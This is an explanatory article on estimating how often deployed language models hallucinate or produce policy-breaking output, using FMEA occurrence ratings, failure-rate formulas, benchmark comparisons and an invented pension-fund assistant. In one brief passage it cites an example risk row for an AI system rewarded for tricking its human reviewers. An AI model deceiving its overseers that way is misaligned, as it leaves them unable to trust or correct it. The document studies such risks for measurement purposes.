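# Estimating how often deployed language models hallucinate or produce harmful output

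## What an occurrence rating is and what a language-model failure rate means

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method for listing the ways a product or process can fail, rating the risk of each, and deciding what to fix first. A team of specialists fills in a worksheet and rates each row for severity, occurrence and detection, usually from 1 to 10. The occurrence rating is the team's estimate of how often the failure or its cause will occur.

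Reliability engineers have begun to apply the method to large language models, the programs behind chatbots and help assistants. The failures that come up most are hallucinations and harmful output. A hallucination is a statement that the model presents as fact but that is false or not supported by the model's assigned source. Harmful output is output that breaks a stated content or safety policy. These failures have real consequences. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which the airline's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. Analysts can't count these failures from returned parts, as they can with hardware. They have benchmark scores, results from red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model fail), production logs and user complaints, each of which measures something different.

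### The FMEA row

A worked row from Accendo Reliability's *Understanding the Fundamental Definitions and Concepts of FMEAs* (2018) concerns the hand brake of a bicycle:

| Column | What the team enters | Hand brake |
|---|---|---|
| Function | What the item should do, and to what standard | Stop the bicycle in the required distance, under all operating conditions |
| Failure mode | The way the item falls short of its function | Too little friction between pads and wheel in heavy rain |
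| Effect | The consequence for the system or the user | The wheel does not slow; possible accident |
| Severity | A rank for the most serious effect | 10 |
| Cause | The specific reason for the failure | Cable breaks |
| Occurrence | A rank for how likely the failure mode and its cause are | 6 |
| Controls | Steps that prevent the cause, and tests that would reveal it | Choice of cable material; durability test |
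| Detection | A rank for how likely the tests are to miss the problem | 4 |

A higher detection rating means that a failure is harder to catch, and a 10 means that no known check would catch it. Many teams multiply the three ratings into a risk priority number, here 10 × 6 × 4 = 240. *Potential Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2008), the car-industry body AIAG's manual for suppliers to Chrysler, Ford and General Motors, advises against using that product as the main measure of risk. Teams need the occurrence rating whether or not they multiply, because it shows which of two equally severe failures is more common.

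The team rates severity and occurrence independently, so a failure mode doesn't get a higher occurrence rating for being frightening. This rule is probably hard to follow when the failure is harmful output.

### What occurrence measures

Accendo Reliability's *The Scale from Remote to Certain* defines occurrence as a rank for how likely an item is to have both the failure mode and its cause. The rank covers the design life of a product or the production run of a manufacturing process. The team bases it on the history of similar items, the preventive controls already in place and how much of the design is new. In one fictitious example, a steering pump fails because someone specified a fluid that was too thin. The team expects one such failure in 2,000 and gives it an occurrence rating of 5.

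Most standards assign the occurrence rating to the cause of a failure. A brake cable, for example, can break because it is made of the wrong material and corrodes, or because it is too thin and develops fatigue cracks. Each cause needs a different remedy, and engineers couldn't tell from a single rating for "cable breaks" which remedy is worth the money.

*DFMEA* (Barry, Davis and Willmer, 2008), a draft analysis of a Ford steering system, lists ten causes for the single failure mode "complete loss of vehicle steering control". All ten have a severity of 10, but each has its own occurrence rating. For example, corrosion gets a 3 and interference between neighbouring parts gets a 2. Corrosion also has a detection rating of 3, which makes its risk priority number 90. After the engineers added a protective coating to the linkage studs, they lowered corrosion's occurrence rating to 2. All the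 ratings are based on a stated assumption of 10 years or 150,000 miles of use.

Occurrence ratings assume that failures can be counted, and the published scales are expressed as rates. Anderson (2001) uses one occurrence per a given number of events, while Mississippi State University's *PFMEA Severity Occurence Detection Criteria* uses defects per million opportunities and ties each rank to the record of similar processes. A factory that has made a million shafts on much the same machine has such a record. Because the behavior of steel changes little over time, the factory can use that record to estimate future failure rates.

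Software has never fit this scheme well. The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) defines failure causes as physical or chemical processes, design and quality defects or misapplied parts, and says it does not apply to software. AIAG allows uses outside manufacturing, such as an administrative process. In a comment at Accendo Reliability, a reader named Dominic Castelli argued that a software bug should always get a 10, since a program that takes the faulty path will fail in the same way every time. Carl Carlson, who writes the series, disagreed. He had seen both high and low ratings for software, because the rating depends on how likely the failure is to arise over the product's life, and a fault on a path that users seldom take can still cause failures only rarely. He gave no method for estimating that likelihood.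 The problem is harder for a language model, since the same request can succeed on one run and fail on the next.

Teams without counts describe occurrence in words. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) includes an example row for an AI system whose training rewards it for tricking human reviewers, with occurrence rated "Low but non-zero". It may not be possible to say more about such a speculative failure. An analyst can give a much more precise estimate for false answers from a working help assistant, because they happen daily and leave records.

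### How a language model produces an answer

A language model takes in a text, called the prompt, and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software running the model then samples a token, which means it picks one at random according to those probabilities. It adds that token to the text and runs the model on the longer text, repeating this until it picks a token that marks the end or the answer reaches a length limit.

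Suppose a user asks in which month a town's bridge opened, and the answer so far reads "The bridge opened in". Say the model gives "March" a probability of 0.80, "May" 0.15 and everything else 0.05 (all invented figures). If March is correct, one run in five produces a wrong month. The wrong answer is as fluent as the right one, and it can get worse as it goes on, because the model computes each later token from the text so far, error included. The probability of a whole output o = (o₁, o₂, …, oₙ) for a prompt x is the product of the steps:

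P(o | x) = P(o₁ | x) × P(o₂ | x, o₁) × … × P(oₙ | x, o₁, …, oₙ₋₁)

A prompt therefore leads to a distribution over possible answers, some sound and some not. A single test run shows one draw from it.

The user's question is only part of what the model receives. The operator usually adds a system prompt before it, with standing instructions about tone and scope, and a search step may add passages from the operator's documents. The model may be able to call tools such as a calculator, and filters may block an answer before the user sees it. The system configuration includes all of these, the model version and sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how strongly sampling favours the most probable token. Any part of the configuration can cause a failure. Pan and colleagues describe an example in which a maintenance assistant retrieves a superseded procedure, a language model presents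 it as current and a technician follows it. The resulting action is wrong even though no component seems to have failed in isolation.

### The failure rate as a double average

Two things vary from one use to the next: what the user asks, and which answer the sampling happens to produce. The failure rate averages over both:

r = E[x from D] E[o from M(x)] [1 if o fails, else 0]

D is the distribution of prompts x, M is the system in its full configuration, M(x) is its distribution of outputs for prompt x, and E is an average. The last bracket equals 1 or 0 for each output.

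The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. Hold one prompt fixed, sample the model again and again, and average the ones and zeros. The result is the elicitation probability, the chance that this particular prompt produces the failure; for the bridge question it is 0.20. Call it q(x). The outer average then weights each prompt by how often it turns up:

r = sum over all x of D(x) × q(x)

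In an ordinary deterministic program, q(x) is 1 for inputs that reach the bug and 0 for all others, so r is the share of use that reaches the bug. Castelli was therefore right that q(x) can be 1 for a software bug, but this doesn't mean that r is 1. With a language model, q(x) can also take any value between 0 and 1. An analyst who tries each prompt once will learn little about any single prompt, but the average over many prompts can still be sound.

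Take the bridge question together with a second prompt, a question that the model answers from a document in front of it, and let the second fail once in 100 runs. If users ask the second question 90% of the time, then

r = 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.029

If they ask the two equally often, r is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.105. The failure rate has more than tripled, although the model has not changed. For a deployed product, the right D is the operational profile, the mix of requests its users actually make. A benchmark has its own D, which its makers chose for other reasons.

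Changes to M can alter how often the model fails on a given question, but they leave D unchanged. If the operator sets the sampling to always take the most probable token, the model never fails the bridge question, because that token is "March". If it were "May", the same setting would make the model fail every time. Giving the model the town's records would probably make "March" more likely, and a new model version could make it more or less likely.

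The value of the bracket depends on a grader, either a person or another model, who decides whether an output fails. A grader who does not know when the bridge opened will pass the answer "May", so the bridge question will seem never to fail. A stricter grader who also rejects answers that leave out the year will report more failures from the same transcripts. The measured rate therefore depends on the grader and the grading instructions as well as on the system.

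So we can't say how often a model hallucinates until we fix the prompts, the configuration and the grader. Pan and colleagues reach much the same conclusion from an engineering perspective. They note that rankings of AI agents shift with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulty, the runtime and the judge, and they conclude that an incident rate should be treated as a property of a versioned measurement specification, not of the model alone. They also want evidence for the exact configuration in use, and a fresh test of the affected parts whenever a prompt, policy, model or tool changes. This standard is hard to meet for a product whose operator edits the system prompt every week, but the formula doesn't justify a weaker default, because even a small edit can change M(x) for every prompt at once.

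### A pension fund's help assistant

An invented example makes the problem concrete. A pension fund runs a help assistant on its website, built on a language model, and the assistant gives 20,000 responses a day. The fund sorts this traffic by task and by language:

| Slice of the invented fund's traffic | Share | Responses a day |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered from supplied documents | 70% | 14,000 |
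| Open factual questions | 20% | 4,000 |
| Individual calculations | 10% | 2,000 |
| In English | 85% | 17,000 |
| In Spanish | 15% | 3,000 |

The two splits divide the same 20,000 responses, once by task type and once by language. Each type of task is prone to different errors. The model can get a document question wrong because the search step returns last year's rules, an open question because it makes up a plausible figure, and a calculation because it makes an arithmetic mistake.

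In the fund's FMEA, the function is to answer members' questions correctly, and the failure mode is "gives false information". One effect might be that a member retires two years early because a pension estimate was too high. The team can rate severity by considering such effects, and detection by examining the checks between the model and the member. Rating occurrence requires a failure rate, and two features of the classical definition make that rate hard to determine.

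The first is the cause. Under the standards, each cause gets its own rating, but the rate r counts false answers whatever produced them. If the logs show which document the search step returned, the fund can separate errors that came from outdated rules and give them their own row, which is worth doing because they are easy to fix. An invented figure and a misread passage are harder to tell apart from outside the model. The practical course is to estimate the rate for the failure mode first, then divide it among causes where the records allow. The rates for the causes add up to r if each false answer is assigned exactly one cause, but the ratings can't be added because they are ranks.

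The design-life wording causes the other difficulty. A car maker sells many thousands of steering pumps and can ask what share of them will fail. The fund has one assistant, which will almost certainly give a false answer at some point in its life. Even if only one response in 10,000 were false, it would give about two false responses a day, or 730 a year. Read literally, the definition would put nearly every language-model failure at the top of the scale, and the rating would no longer separate common failures from rare ones. The fund therefore has to divide its failures by the number of opportunities to fail, which here is the number of responses. Reliability engineers call that denominator exposure, and Pan and colleagues list miles, task-hours and tool calls as other measures of it.

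The fund's analyst does not have such a count yet. The analyst has to choose an occurrence rating for "gives false information" using a vendor's benchmark score, a red-team report, logged conversations and a folder of complaints. Each source has its own prompts and its own definition of failure, and some come from an earlier version of the model.

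## Deciding what counts as a failure and per what unit

The pension fund's analyst can't compare a benchmark score with a log sample until both measure the same thing. Two people can read the same transcripts and report rates that differ more than tenfold, because one counts false statements and the other counts conversations that contain at least one. So before counting, the analyst needs a written definition that settles what makes a statement wrong, how serious an error must be, how to treat non-answers, whether to count before or after the filters, and which denominator to use.

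### False, unsupported or against policy

A statement can fail because it is false or because its source doesn't support it. Suppose a fund's document gives last year's contribution limit as the current one, and an assistant repeats it. The statement is false even though the document supports it. If the assistant then adds a correct fact about income tax that isn't in the document, that statement is true but unsupported. A grader who has only the document will pass the first statement and fail the second, while a grader who can look up the current rules will do the opposite.

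For a tool that summarises contracts, the document is the better standard, because the tool's job is to report what the text says. The fund needs to check statements against the facts instead, because its failure mode is "gives false information" and a member who relies on an outdated limit loses money whatever the source of the limit. Recording whether the document supported each false statement is still useful, because it helps show whether the error came from the document or the model.

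The severity rating reflects a failure mode's worst effect. If the fund counts every minor error, such as a wrong founding year, and pairs that count with the severity of a ruined retirement plan, the row will overstate the risk. The fund can avoid this by giving major errors their own row.

Harmful output is judged against a written policy, and the same questions come up. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), which describes the company's tests of that model, reports that the share of acceptable responses in the "hate" category fell to 0.868, from 0.943 for the previous model. OpenAI traced the drop to requests to translate text with disallowed content, which its policies permit, so the scoring had wrongly counted acceptable outputs as failures. OpenAI's earlier *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a real drop in performance on one category of sexual content, but researchers who read the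 outputs judged the violations to be of low severity.

### Refusals and "I don't know"

An assistant that declines to answer avoids saying anything false but doesn't help the user. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two small models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions that each have one right answer. The last two rows below are ratios of figures in the first three.

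| SimpleQA result | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No specific answer | 52% | 1% |
| Right answer | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong answer | 26% | 75% |
| Wrong, as a share of attempted answers | 54% | 76% |
| Wrong, as a share of everything not right | 33% | 99% |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate than the more cautious model, but it gives wrong answers almost three times as often because it guesses when it doesn't know. OpenAI argues that accuracy scores encourage this habit, since guessing a stranger's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point and admitting ignorance earns nothing. Using "100% minus accuracy" as the hallucination rate would count the cautious model's refusals to guess as errors and give it a rate of 78%, three times its true error rate.

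The table also shows how much the same model's rate can change with the denominator. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks models, gave GPT-5.5 a hallucination rate of 86%. As the blogger karozieminski points out, that is the share of its non-correct responses in which it made something up instead of abstaining. The model answered 57% of the questions correctly, so it made up answers to roughly 0.86 × 43%, or 37%, of all questions.

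Whether a model abstains also depends on the operator's instructions. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test that removed the images from questions about charts and checked whether the model would answer anyway. GPT-5.2 Thinking answered 54% of the time under lenient output rules and 88.8% of the time under strict ones such as "Only output an integer". Its predecessor answered about 34% of the time under both. A fund whose system prompt demands a euro or dollar amount in every reply may be causing false answers that the model would not otherwise give.

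The fund should sort every response into right, wrong or unanswered. Unanswered questions stay in the denominator of the false-information rate and are also counted in a separate row, "does not answer". Without that row, an assistant that refused every question would have a false-information rate of zero, and the worksheet would show only an improvement.

### Before or after the filters

An analyst can count failures before or after filters act. OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of conversation turns with GPT-5.5 would potentially break its harassment policy. This estimate covers the model alone, and OpenAI expects a lower rate in production because other safeguards operate there. The figure is useful for comparing models, but it probably overstates how often users see such output.

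In an FMEA, a team that counts only the failures that get past a filter, and also credits the filter in the detection rating, lowers the estimated risk twice for the same safeguard. The invented fund can count false statements before or after its filter, because the filter screens only for abusive language and the rate is the same either way.

### Claims and responses in OpenAI's production figures

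The launch of GPT-5 in August 2025 produced an unusually clear example of how much the unit matters. OpenAI took prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and had four models answer them with web browsing available. GPT-5-thinking was the new reasoning model and o3 its predecessor; GPT-5-main was the new fast model and GPT-4o its predecessor. OpenAI reported these results:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with at least one major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response |
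|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

A claim is a single factual assertion, such as a date or an amount. The first column counts claims with a minor or major error, but the second counts only responses with a major error. o3 does slightly better than GPT-4o per claim and slightly worse per response, though gaps this small may be noise.

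A language model with web access extracted and graded the claims. OpenAI had people assess some of these claims independently, and they agreed with the grader on 75%. When staff inspected the disagreements, they found that the grader tended to catch errors the people had missed. The comparison between the four models is fairly reliable because the same grader marked them all. The absolute rates are much less certain, because disagreement on 25% of claims is large next to a rate of 4.5%. OpenAI was also testing its own product, using prompts it chose and a grader it built.

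Claims are harder to count than responses. For a separate test on public benchmarks, OpenAI had o3 list the factual claims in each response. Other runs of o3 then received the claims in batches of ten, searched the web and marked each one true, false or unsure. With any such procedure, the count depends on how the grader divides sentences into claims. "The fund, founded in 1962, pays on the first of the month" could be one claim or two. The analyst also has to decide how to treat claims marked unsure.

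OpenAI has since released several newer generations of models. The latest figures that compare reasonably well seem to be those in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), from December of that year:

| Answers with an error | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| With search | 8.8% | 6.1% |
| Without search | 12.7% | 12.0% |

GPT-5.2's 6.1% doesn't show that it is less reliable than GPT-5-thinking, at 4.8%, because the newer count appears to include errors of any size, and the two tests may also differ in prompts and grader. OpenAI also ran the newer test at maximum reasoning effort, which is not how most people use the product. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports safety tests run at the lowest reasoning settings to reflect the vast majority of usage.

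OpenAI reported a hallucination rate below 1% for GPT-5.2 Thinking with browsing in five subject areas, including finance and tax. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI had defined "hallucination rate" as a share of claims. If OpenAI kept that definition, the figure is little help in estimating how many answers on tax contain a mistake.

OpenAI's more recent hallucination tests use harder prompts. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol had factual error rates roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant on three deliberately difficult prompt sets. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers OpenAI's current flagship, reports hallucination results only for conversations in which users had flagged an error, and OpenAI warns against reading those results as production rates. These tests are evidence that the models have improved, but they can't replace the 2025 figures as estimates of error rates in everyday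 use.

A reported improvement needs a unit as well. In OpenAI's test of GPT-5.5, also on flagged conversations, the model's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than those of GPT-5.4, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often. GPT-5.5 made more claims per response, so each response had more chances to include an error.

### Why a claim rate does not convert by formula

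If a vendor gives only a per-claim rate, it is tempting to calculate the per-response rate. Let p be the share of claims that are false and k the number of claims in a response. If errors are independent, all k claims are correct with probability (1 − p)^k, so the share of responses with at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)^k

GPT-5-thinking made 7.2 correct claims per response. Those were 95.5% of its claims, so it made about 7.5 in all. The formula then gives

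1 − (1 − 0.045)^7.5 ≈ 0.29

That is 29% of responses, against the 4.8% that OpenAI reported. For o3 the formula gives about 70%, against 22.0%.

Part of the gap comes from definition, since the 29% includes responses with only minor errors. The rest comes from clustering. One bad web page or misunderstood question can produce several false claims in the same answer while other answers have none, so the errors fall on fewer responses than they would if they were independent.

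A different formula gives a sense of how much each reason contributes, and it holds whether or not errors are independent:

share of responses with an error = (claims per response × share of claims that are false) ÷ (false claims per faulty response)

GPT-5-thinking makes an average of 7.5 × 0.045, or about 0.34, false claims per response. If clustering alone explained the 4.8%, each faulty response would need 0.34 ÷ 0.048 ≈ 7 false claims, which is nearly every claim in an average answer. That is hard to believe, so many of the errors must have been minor. With no clustering, about one false claim in seven would have to be major to produce the 4.8%. The truth is probably somewhere between these extremes, but the published averages are not enough to determine where.

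### The pension assistant in three units

In the invented pension example, the analyst uses graded logs, corrected for the grader's mistakes, to estimate that 3.2% of responses contain a false statement. At 20,000 responses a day, that is 640 faulty responses.

Suppose that each conversation contains four responses, which gives 5,000 conversations a day. If responses fail independently, the share of conversations with at least one false statement is

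1 − (1 − 0.032)^4 ≈ 0.122

or 12.2%. This calculation relies on the same assumption that failed for claims. If no conversation ever had two faulty responses, the 640 would fall in 640 conversations, or 12.8%. If faulty responses always came four at a time, they would affect only 160 conversations, or 3.2%. The model reads its own earlier answers as the conversation goes on, so a wrong retirement age in the first answer may well return in the third. The 12.2% is therefore probably too high, and the fund could replace it with a direct count by grading whole conversations.

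For the per-claim rate, the analyst needs two more numbers from the graded sample. Say that a response contains six claims on average, and a faulty response contains 1.3 false ones. Then

0.032 × 1.3 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.007

or about 0.7% of claims.

| Unit in the invented example | With a false statement, per day | Total per day | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | 832 | 120,000 | 0.7% |
| Response | 640 | 20,000 | 3.2% |
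| Conversation, if responses fail independently | about 610 | 5,000 | 12.2% |

All three rates describe the same assistant on the same day, although they could lead to different occurrence ratings. A rate per member is also possible, but it depends on how much each member uses the assistant. Someone who receives ten responses in a year would have about a 28% chance of receiving at least one false statement, again assuming independence.

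The choice of unit needs particular care when measuring harmful output in conversations. OpenAI's standard tests score only the final response, while its tests on simulated long conversations score every assistant message and report the share that complies with policy. Neither figure is the share of conversations that contain a violation.

The fund uses the response as its unit because it already records traffic in responses, and a response is roughly one attempt to answer a member's question. The per-claim rate is still useful for interpreting other people's figures. If a vendor offered a replacement with a hallucination rate of 1% of claims, about 4.6% of its responses would contain false statements, compared with 3.2% now. This assumes answers of the same length and the same 1.3 false claims in each faulty one.

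## Weighting benchmark rates by the tasks users bring

Two tests that count failures in the same unit can still give one model very different rates because they use different tasks. In OpenAI's own test with web search, 6.1% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's answers contained an error. On HalluHard, a benchmark of difficult legal, medical, research and programming questions, the same model, also with web search, had a hallucination rate of 38.2%. A pension fund's members send different prompts from those in either test, so the fund's analyst needs a rate for each type of task and each type's share of traffic.

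### Summarising a supplied document

Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting hallucinations, runs a public leaderboard that tests models on the narrow task of summarising an article. Vectara instructs the model to use only the information in the passage, to infer nothing and to keep the summary within 20% of the passage's length. Its detection model, HHEM, scores each summary from 0 to 1, and the published hallucination rate is the share of completed summaries that score below 0.5. A model could lower its rate by refusing to summarise the hard articles, so Vectara also publishes the share of articles summarised.

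In late 2025 Vectara replaced the 1,000 articles in the original test with 7,731 new ones, because the strongest models scored too similarly on the old set. The new set includes texts of up to 32,000 tokens from fields such as law, medicine and finance, and about half of it is complex material such as technical manuals. Hallucination rates were much higher than before. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest, at 3.3%, while GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 all exceeded 10% and Gemini 3 Pro reached 13.6%. Rates were higher for complex articles and generally rose with length.

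Oddly, a lightweight model did better than the leading reasoning models. The ban on inference may be part of the reason, since a model that infers something true but unstated breaks the rule. If so, some of these failures would not matter to the pension fund, which checks statements against the facts.

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes another Vectara grader, FaithJudge, a language model that judges outputs using hallucinations that people have already marked. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering from documents found by a search step.) Its tests include answering questions from a document, which is closer to the fund's main task than summarising. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists hallucination rates for selected models from 6.26% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.74% for Qwen2.5-72B, with GPT-4o at 15.85%. Most of these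 models are now old, but the figures show that supplying a document doesn't prevent hallucination.

### Short factual recall

In a recall test, the model is given no document and must answer from what it learned in training. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a paper by Declan Jackson and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, describes one such test, in which an automated agent writes factual questions from reliable texts and people review the questions. The original version had 6,000 questions in six fields, including law, health and business. Each response is graded as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

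The test's "hallucination rate" leaves correct answers out of the denominator, so an analyst has to convert it to the share of all questions answered incorrectly, as with GPT-5.5 earlier. An analyst can also get that share by subtracting the benchmark's net score from the percentage correct, because the net score appears to be the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect. GPT-5.5 got 57% right and about 37% wrong, and the difference of 20 matches the score that Artificial Analysis published. The figures marked "about" below come from applying the same arithmetic to two leading models in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026).

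| AA-Omniscience v1.1, October 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Net score | 46 | 54 |
| Correct | 68% | about 59% |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | about 22% | about 5% |
| Hallucination rate as published or derived | about 69% | 11% |

Claude Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly, but it also gives nearly five times as many wrong answers. A low hallucination rate also doesn't mean that a model can answer many questions correctly. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that presumably declined almost every question it couldn't answer correctly. OpenAI makes a similar point with the example of a question in Māori. A small model with no Māori can say that it doesn't know the answer, while a model with a little Māori has to judge how reliable its answer would be.

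For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy to separate the models. Most models' scores fell as a result, even though the models hadn't changed, as also happened with Vectara's new articles. Benchmark makers have good reason to remove easy questions, because a test that every strong model passes can't be used to rank them. But this makes benchmark prompts harder over time for reasons unrelated to what users ask.

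### Long answers and professional fields

Long answers contain more claims for a grader to check. In the OpenAI test described earlier, 4.8% of GPT-5-thinking's responses to ordinary ChatGPT prompts contained a major error.

HalluHard uses much harder prompts. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that the benchmark has 950 initial questions about legal cases, medical guidelines, research and programming. A separate model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions in each conversation. Claude Opus 4.5 with web search was the best configuration and hallucinated in about 30% of cases, compared with around 60% without search. These are averages over all four fields, so they don't give a rate for law or medicine alone.

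The results for three models show how much the rate can vary with the task. The GPT-5 figure for AA-Omniscience comes from the launch announcement, in which Artificial Analysis (2025) reported a hallucination rate of 28% for Claude 4.5 Haiku, less than a third of GPT-5's.

| Test | What the rate counts | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's tests, with search | Responses with an error | 4.8% (major errors only) | 6.1% | – |
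| Vectara's new articles | Completed summaries that HHEM rejects | over 10% | – | 13.6% |
| AA-Omniscience, original version | Wrong answers among those not correct | over 84% | – | – |
| AA-Omniscience, original version | Wrong answers among all questions | – | – | at most 44% |
| HalluHard, with search | Hallucinated cases | – | 38.2% | – |
| HalluHard, without search | Hallucinated cases | – | 53.8% | 61.9% |

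The 44% is an upper limit because Gemini 3 Pro answered 56% of the questions correctly and may have declined some of the others. The rows also use different graders and reasoning settings, so the gaps between them don't measure the effect of the task alone. Still, grading differences are unlikely to explain all of the sixfold gap for GPT-5.2 Thinking.

### Why the rates differ

A model that has a source can copy the answer from it instead of relying on memory. On HalluHard, web search halved Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate and cut GPT-5.2 Thinking's by a little under a third. The benefit depends on finding the right source and reading it properly. Vectara's test always provides the right source, so models fail it only by departing from that source.

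Language models recall rare facts least reliably. OpenAI attributes this to how models learn, which is by predicting the next word in a huge amount of text. Spelling mistakes disappear as models grow because spelling follows patterns that appear throughout that text. A pet's birthday follows no pattern, so a model that has rarely or never seen the date can only guess. When OpenAI asked a widely used chatbot for the title of a dissertation by Adam Kalai, one of its researchers, the chatbot gave three different titles, all wrong. A pension assistant is likewise less reliable on the rule for people who joined a particular fund in 1987, which perhaps only one web page gives, than on the state retirement age, which thousands of pages give.

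Output length affects the hallucination rate because each additional claim can be false. Under Vectara's rules, a summary of a 32,000-token article can run to 6,400 tokens, and one unsupported sentence may be enough for the whole summary to count as hallucinated. However, a longer article also gives the model more to misread, and Vectara's results don't allow the two effects to be separated.

The contrast between Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon suggests that letting a model abstain has a large effect on its recall test results. It matters less when the answer is in a document. An operator who instructs an assistant to always answer could therefore greatly raise the hallucination rate for open questions while barely changing the rate for document questions.

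These causes apply across subject areas. A question about pension law can be easy if the assistant is given the statute and hard otherwise. Subject still matters, since Vectara found consistent differences between subject areas even when the article was supplied, but an analyst who sorts traffic only by subject will mix easy and hard prompts in every category.

### The operational profile

Software engineers faced a version of this problem long before language models. A word processor whose table editor crashes constantly may seem reliable to people who only write letters. John Musa, who worked on software reliability at AT&T Bell Laboratories, developed the operational profile to deal with this. It is a probability distribution over the requests users make. Engineers use it to test the common operations most and to work out how often users will encounter a failure.

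*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) outlines how to build a profile for a language model. The operator collects logs, assigns each request to a category by rules or with an automated classifier, counts the requests in each category and turns the counts into probabilities, then repeats the count as use changes. The invented pension fund got its 70% document questions, 20% open questions and 10% calculations this way. The fund should probably count more than one month of requests, because members may ask for more calculations when their annual statements arrive.

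The categories are the strata of the estimate, so they should separate requests with different failure rates. This is why the fund sorts by task rather than topic. Very fine strata would separate the requests better, but each would contain too few responses to give a reliable rate.

### Reweighting the rates

The failure rate defined earlier averages over every prompt, weighted by how often users send it. Grouping the prompts into strata gives

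r = sum over all s of w_s × r_s

Here w_s is the share of traffic in stratum s, and r_s is the failure rate in that stratum. The weights add up to 1, and all the rates must use the same unit. The formula is exact and does not assume independent failures, but it holds only if r_s is the rate for the prompts that real users send in stratum s.

Suppose the invented fund's assistant, when answering in English, gives false information in 1% of document answers, 8% of open answers and 5% of calculations. It writes 17,000 English responses a day, with the same mix of tasks as overall.

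| English traffic in the invented example | Share | Responses a day | Rate | False responses a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document questions | 70% | 11,900 | 1% | 119 |
| Open questions | 20% | 3,400 | 8% | 272 |
| Calculations | 10% | 1,700 | 5% | 85 |
| All | 100% | 17,000 | 2.8% | 476 |

The calculation behind the last row is

r = 0.70 × 0.01 + 0.20 × 0.08 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.028

The earlier figure of 3.2% is higher because it also covers Spanish, which has its own rates. A plain average of the three English rates would be 4.7%, about two-thirds too high, because it treats calculations as if they were as common as document questions.

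Now suppose that members begin to use the assistant for general financial questions. Open questions rise from 20% to 40% of traffic, and document questions fall from 70% to 50%:

r = 0.50 × 0.01 + 0.40 × 0.08 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.042

The rate rises by half, to 4.2%, and the fund's members receive 714 false responses a day in English, although the assistant is no worse at any task. When traffic moves from one stratum to another, r changes by the share of traffic that moved times the difference between the two rates, here 0.20 × (0.08 − 0.01) = 0.014. The analyst can use this formula to decide how closely to watch the mix of tasks. A shift of the same size between open questions and calculations would change r less, since their rates differ by only three percentage points.

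An error in a stratum's rate affects r most when the stratum makes up a large share of use. If the true rate for document questions were 2% instead of 1%, r would rise by 0.7 percentage points. The rate for calculations would have to be wrong by seven points to have the same effect. The fund therefore needs a precise rate for its most common task, even though that task has the lowest failure rate.

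### A fuller model: HIP-LLM

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues include the weighted sum in a larger statistical model called HIP-LLM, for "hierarchical imprecise probability". The hierarchy has three levels. The whole language model is at the top, below it are domains such as coding and reasoning, and each domain has subdomains. With θ_ij for the probability of success in subdomain j of domain i, the success rates at the higher levels are

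p_i = sum over j of Ω_ij × θ_ij

p_L = sum over i of W_i × p_i

Ω_ij is the subdomain's share of its domain's traffic, and W_i is the domain's share of all traffic. Their product is the weight w_s used above, and 1 − p_L is the failure rate r.

The hierarchy helps most when some subdomains have little data. HIP-LLM treats the success rates within a domain as related, so the estimate for a subdomain with 20 graded answers draws on data from the domain's other subdomains, while the estimate for one with 2,000 depends mostly on its own data. It treats different domains as independent, on the grounds that coding and law, for example, use largely separate skills and training data. This assumption is debatable, because an update that makes a model more willing to guess would probably raise its failure rate in both. Analysts who expect such a link can place the related domains under a common parent.

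The "imprecise" part concerns the prior, which describes what the analyst believes before seeing the data. Two analysts with different priors can reach different estimates from the same small sample, so HIP-LLM uses a set of priors and reports the range of results. The paper gives the example of a coin that lands heads 3 times in 10 tosses. A prior equivalent to having seen 2 heads and 2 tails gives an estimate of 5/14, or 0.36. If each of those prior counts may be anything from 1 to 3, the estimate ranges from 4/14 to 6/14, or 0.29 to 0.43. The paper gives a narrower range of 0.31 to 0.38, which seems to be a mistake. With thousands of tosses, the choice among these priors would hardly change the estimate.

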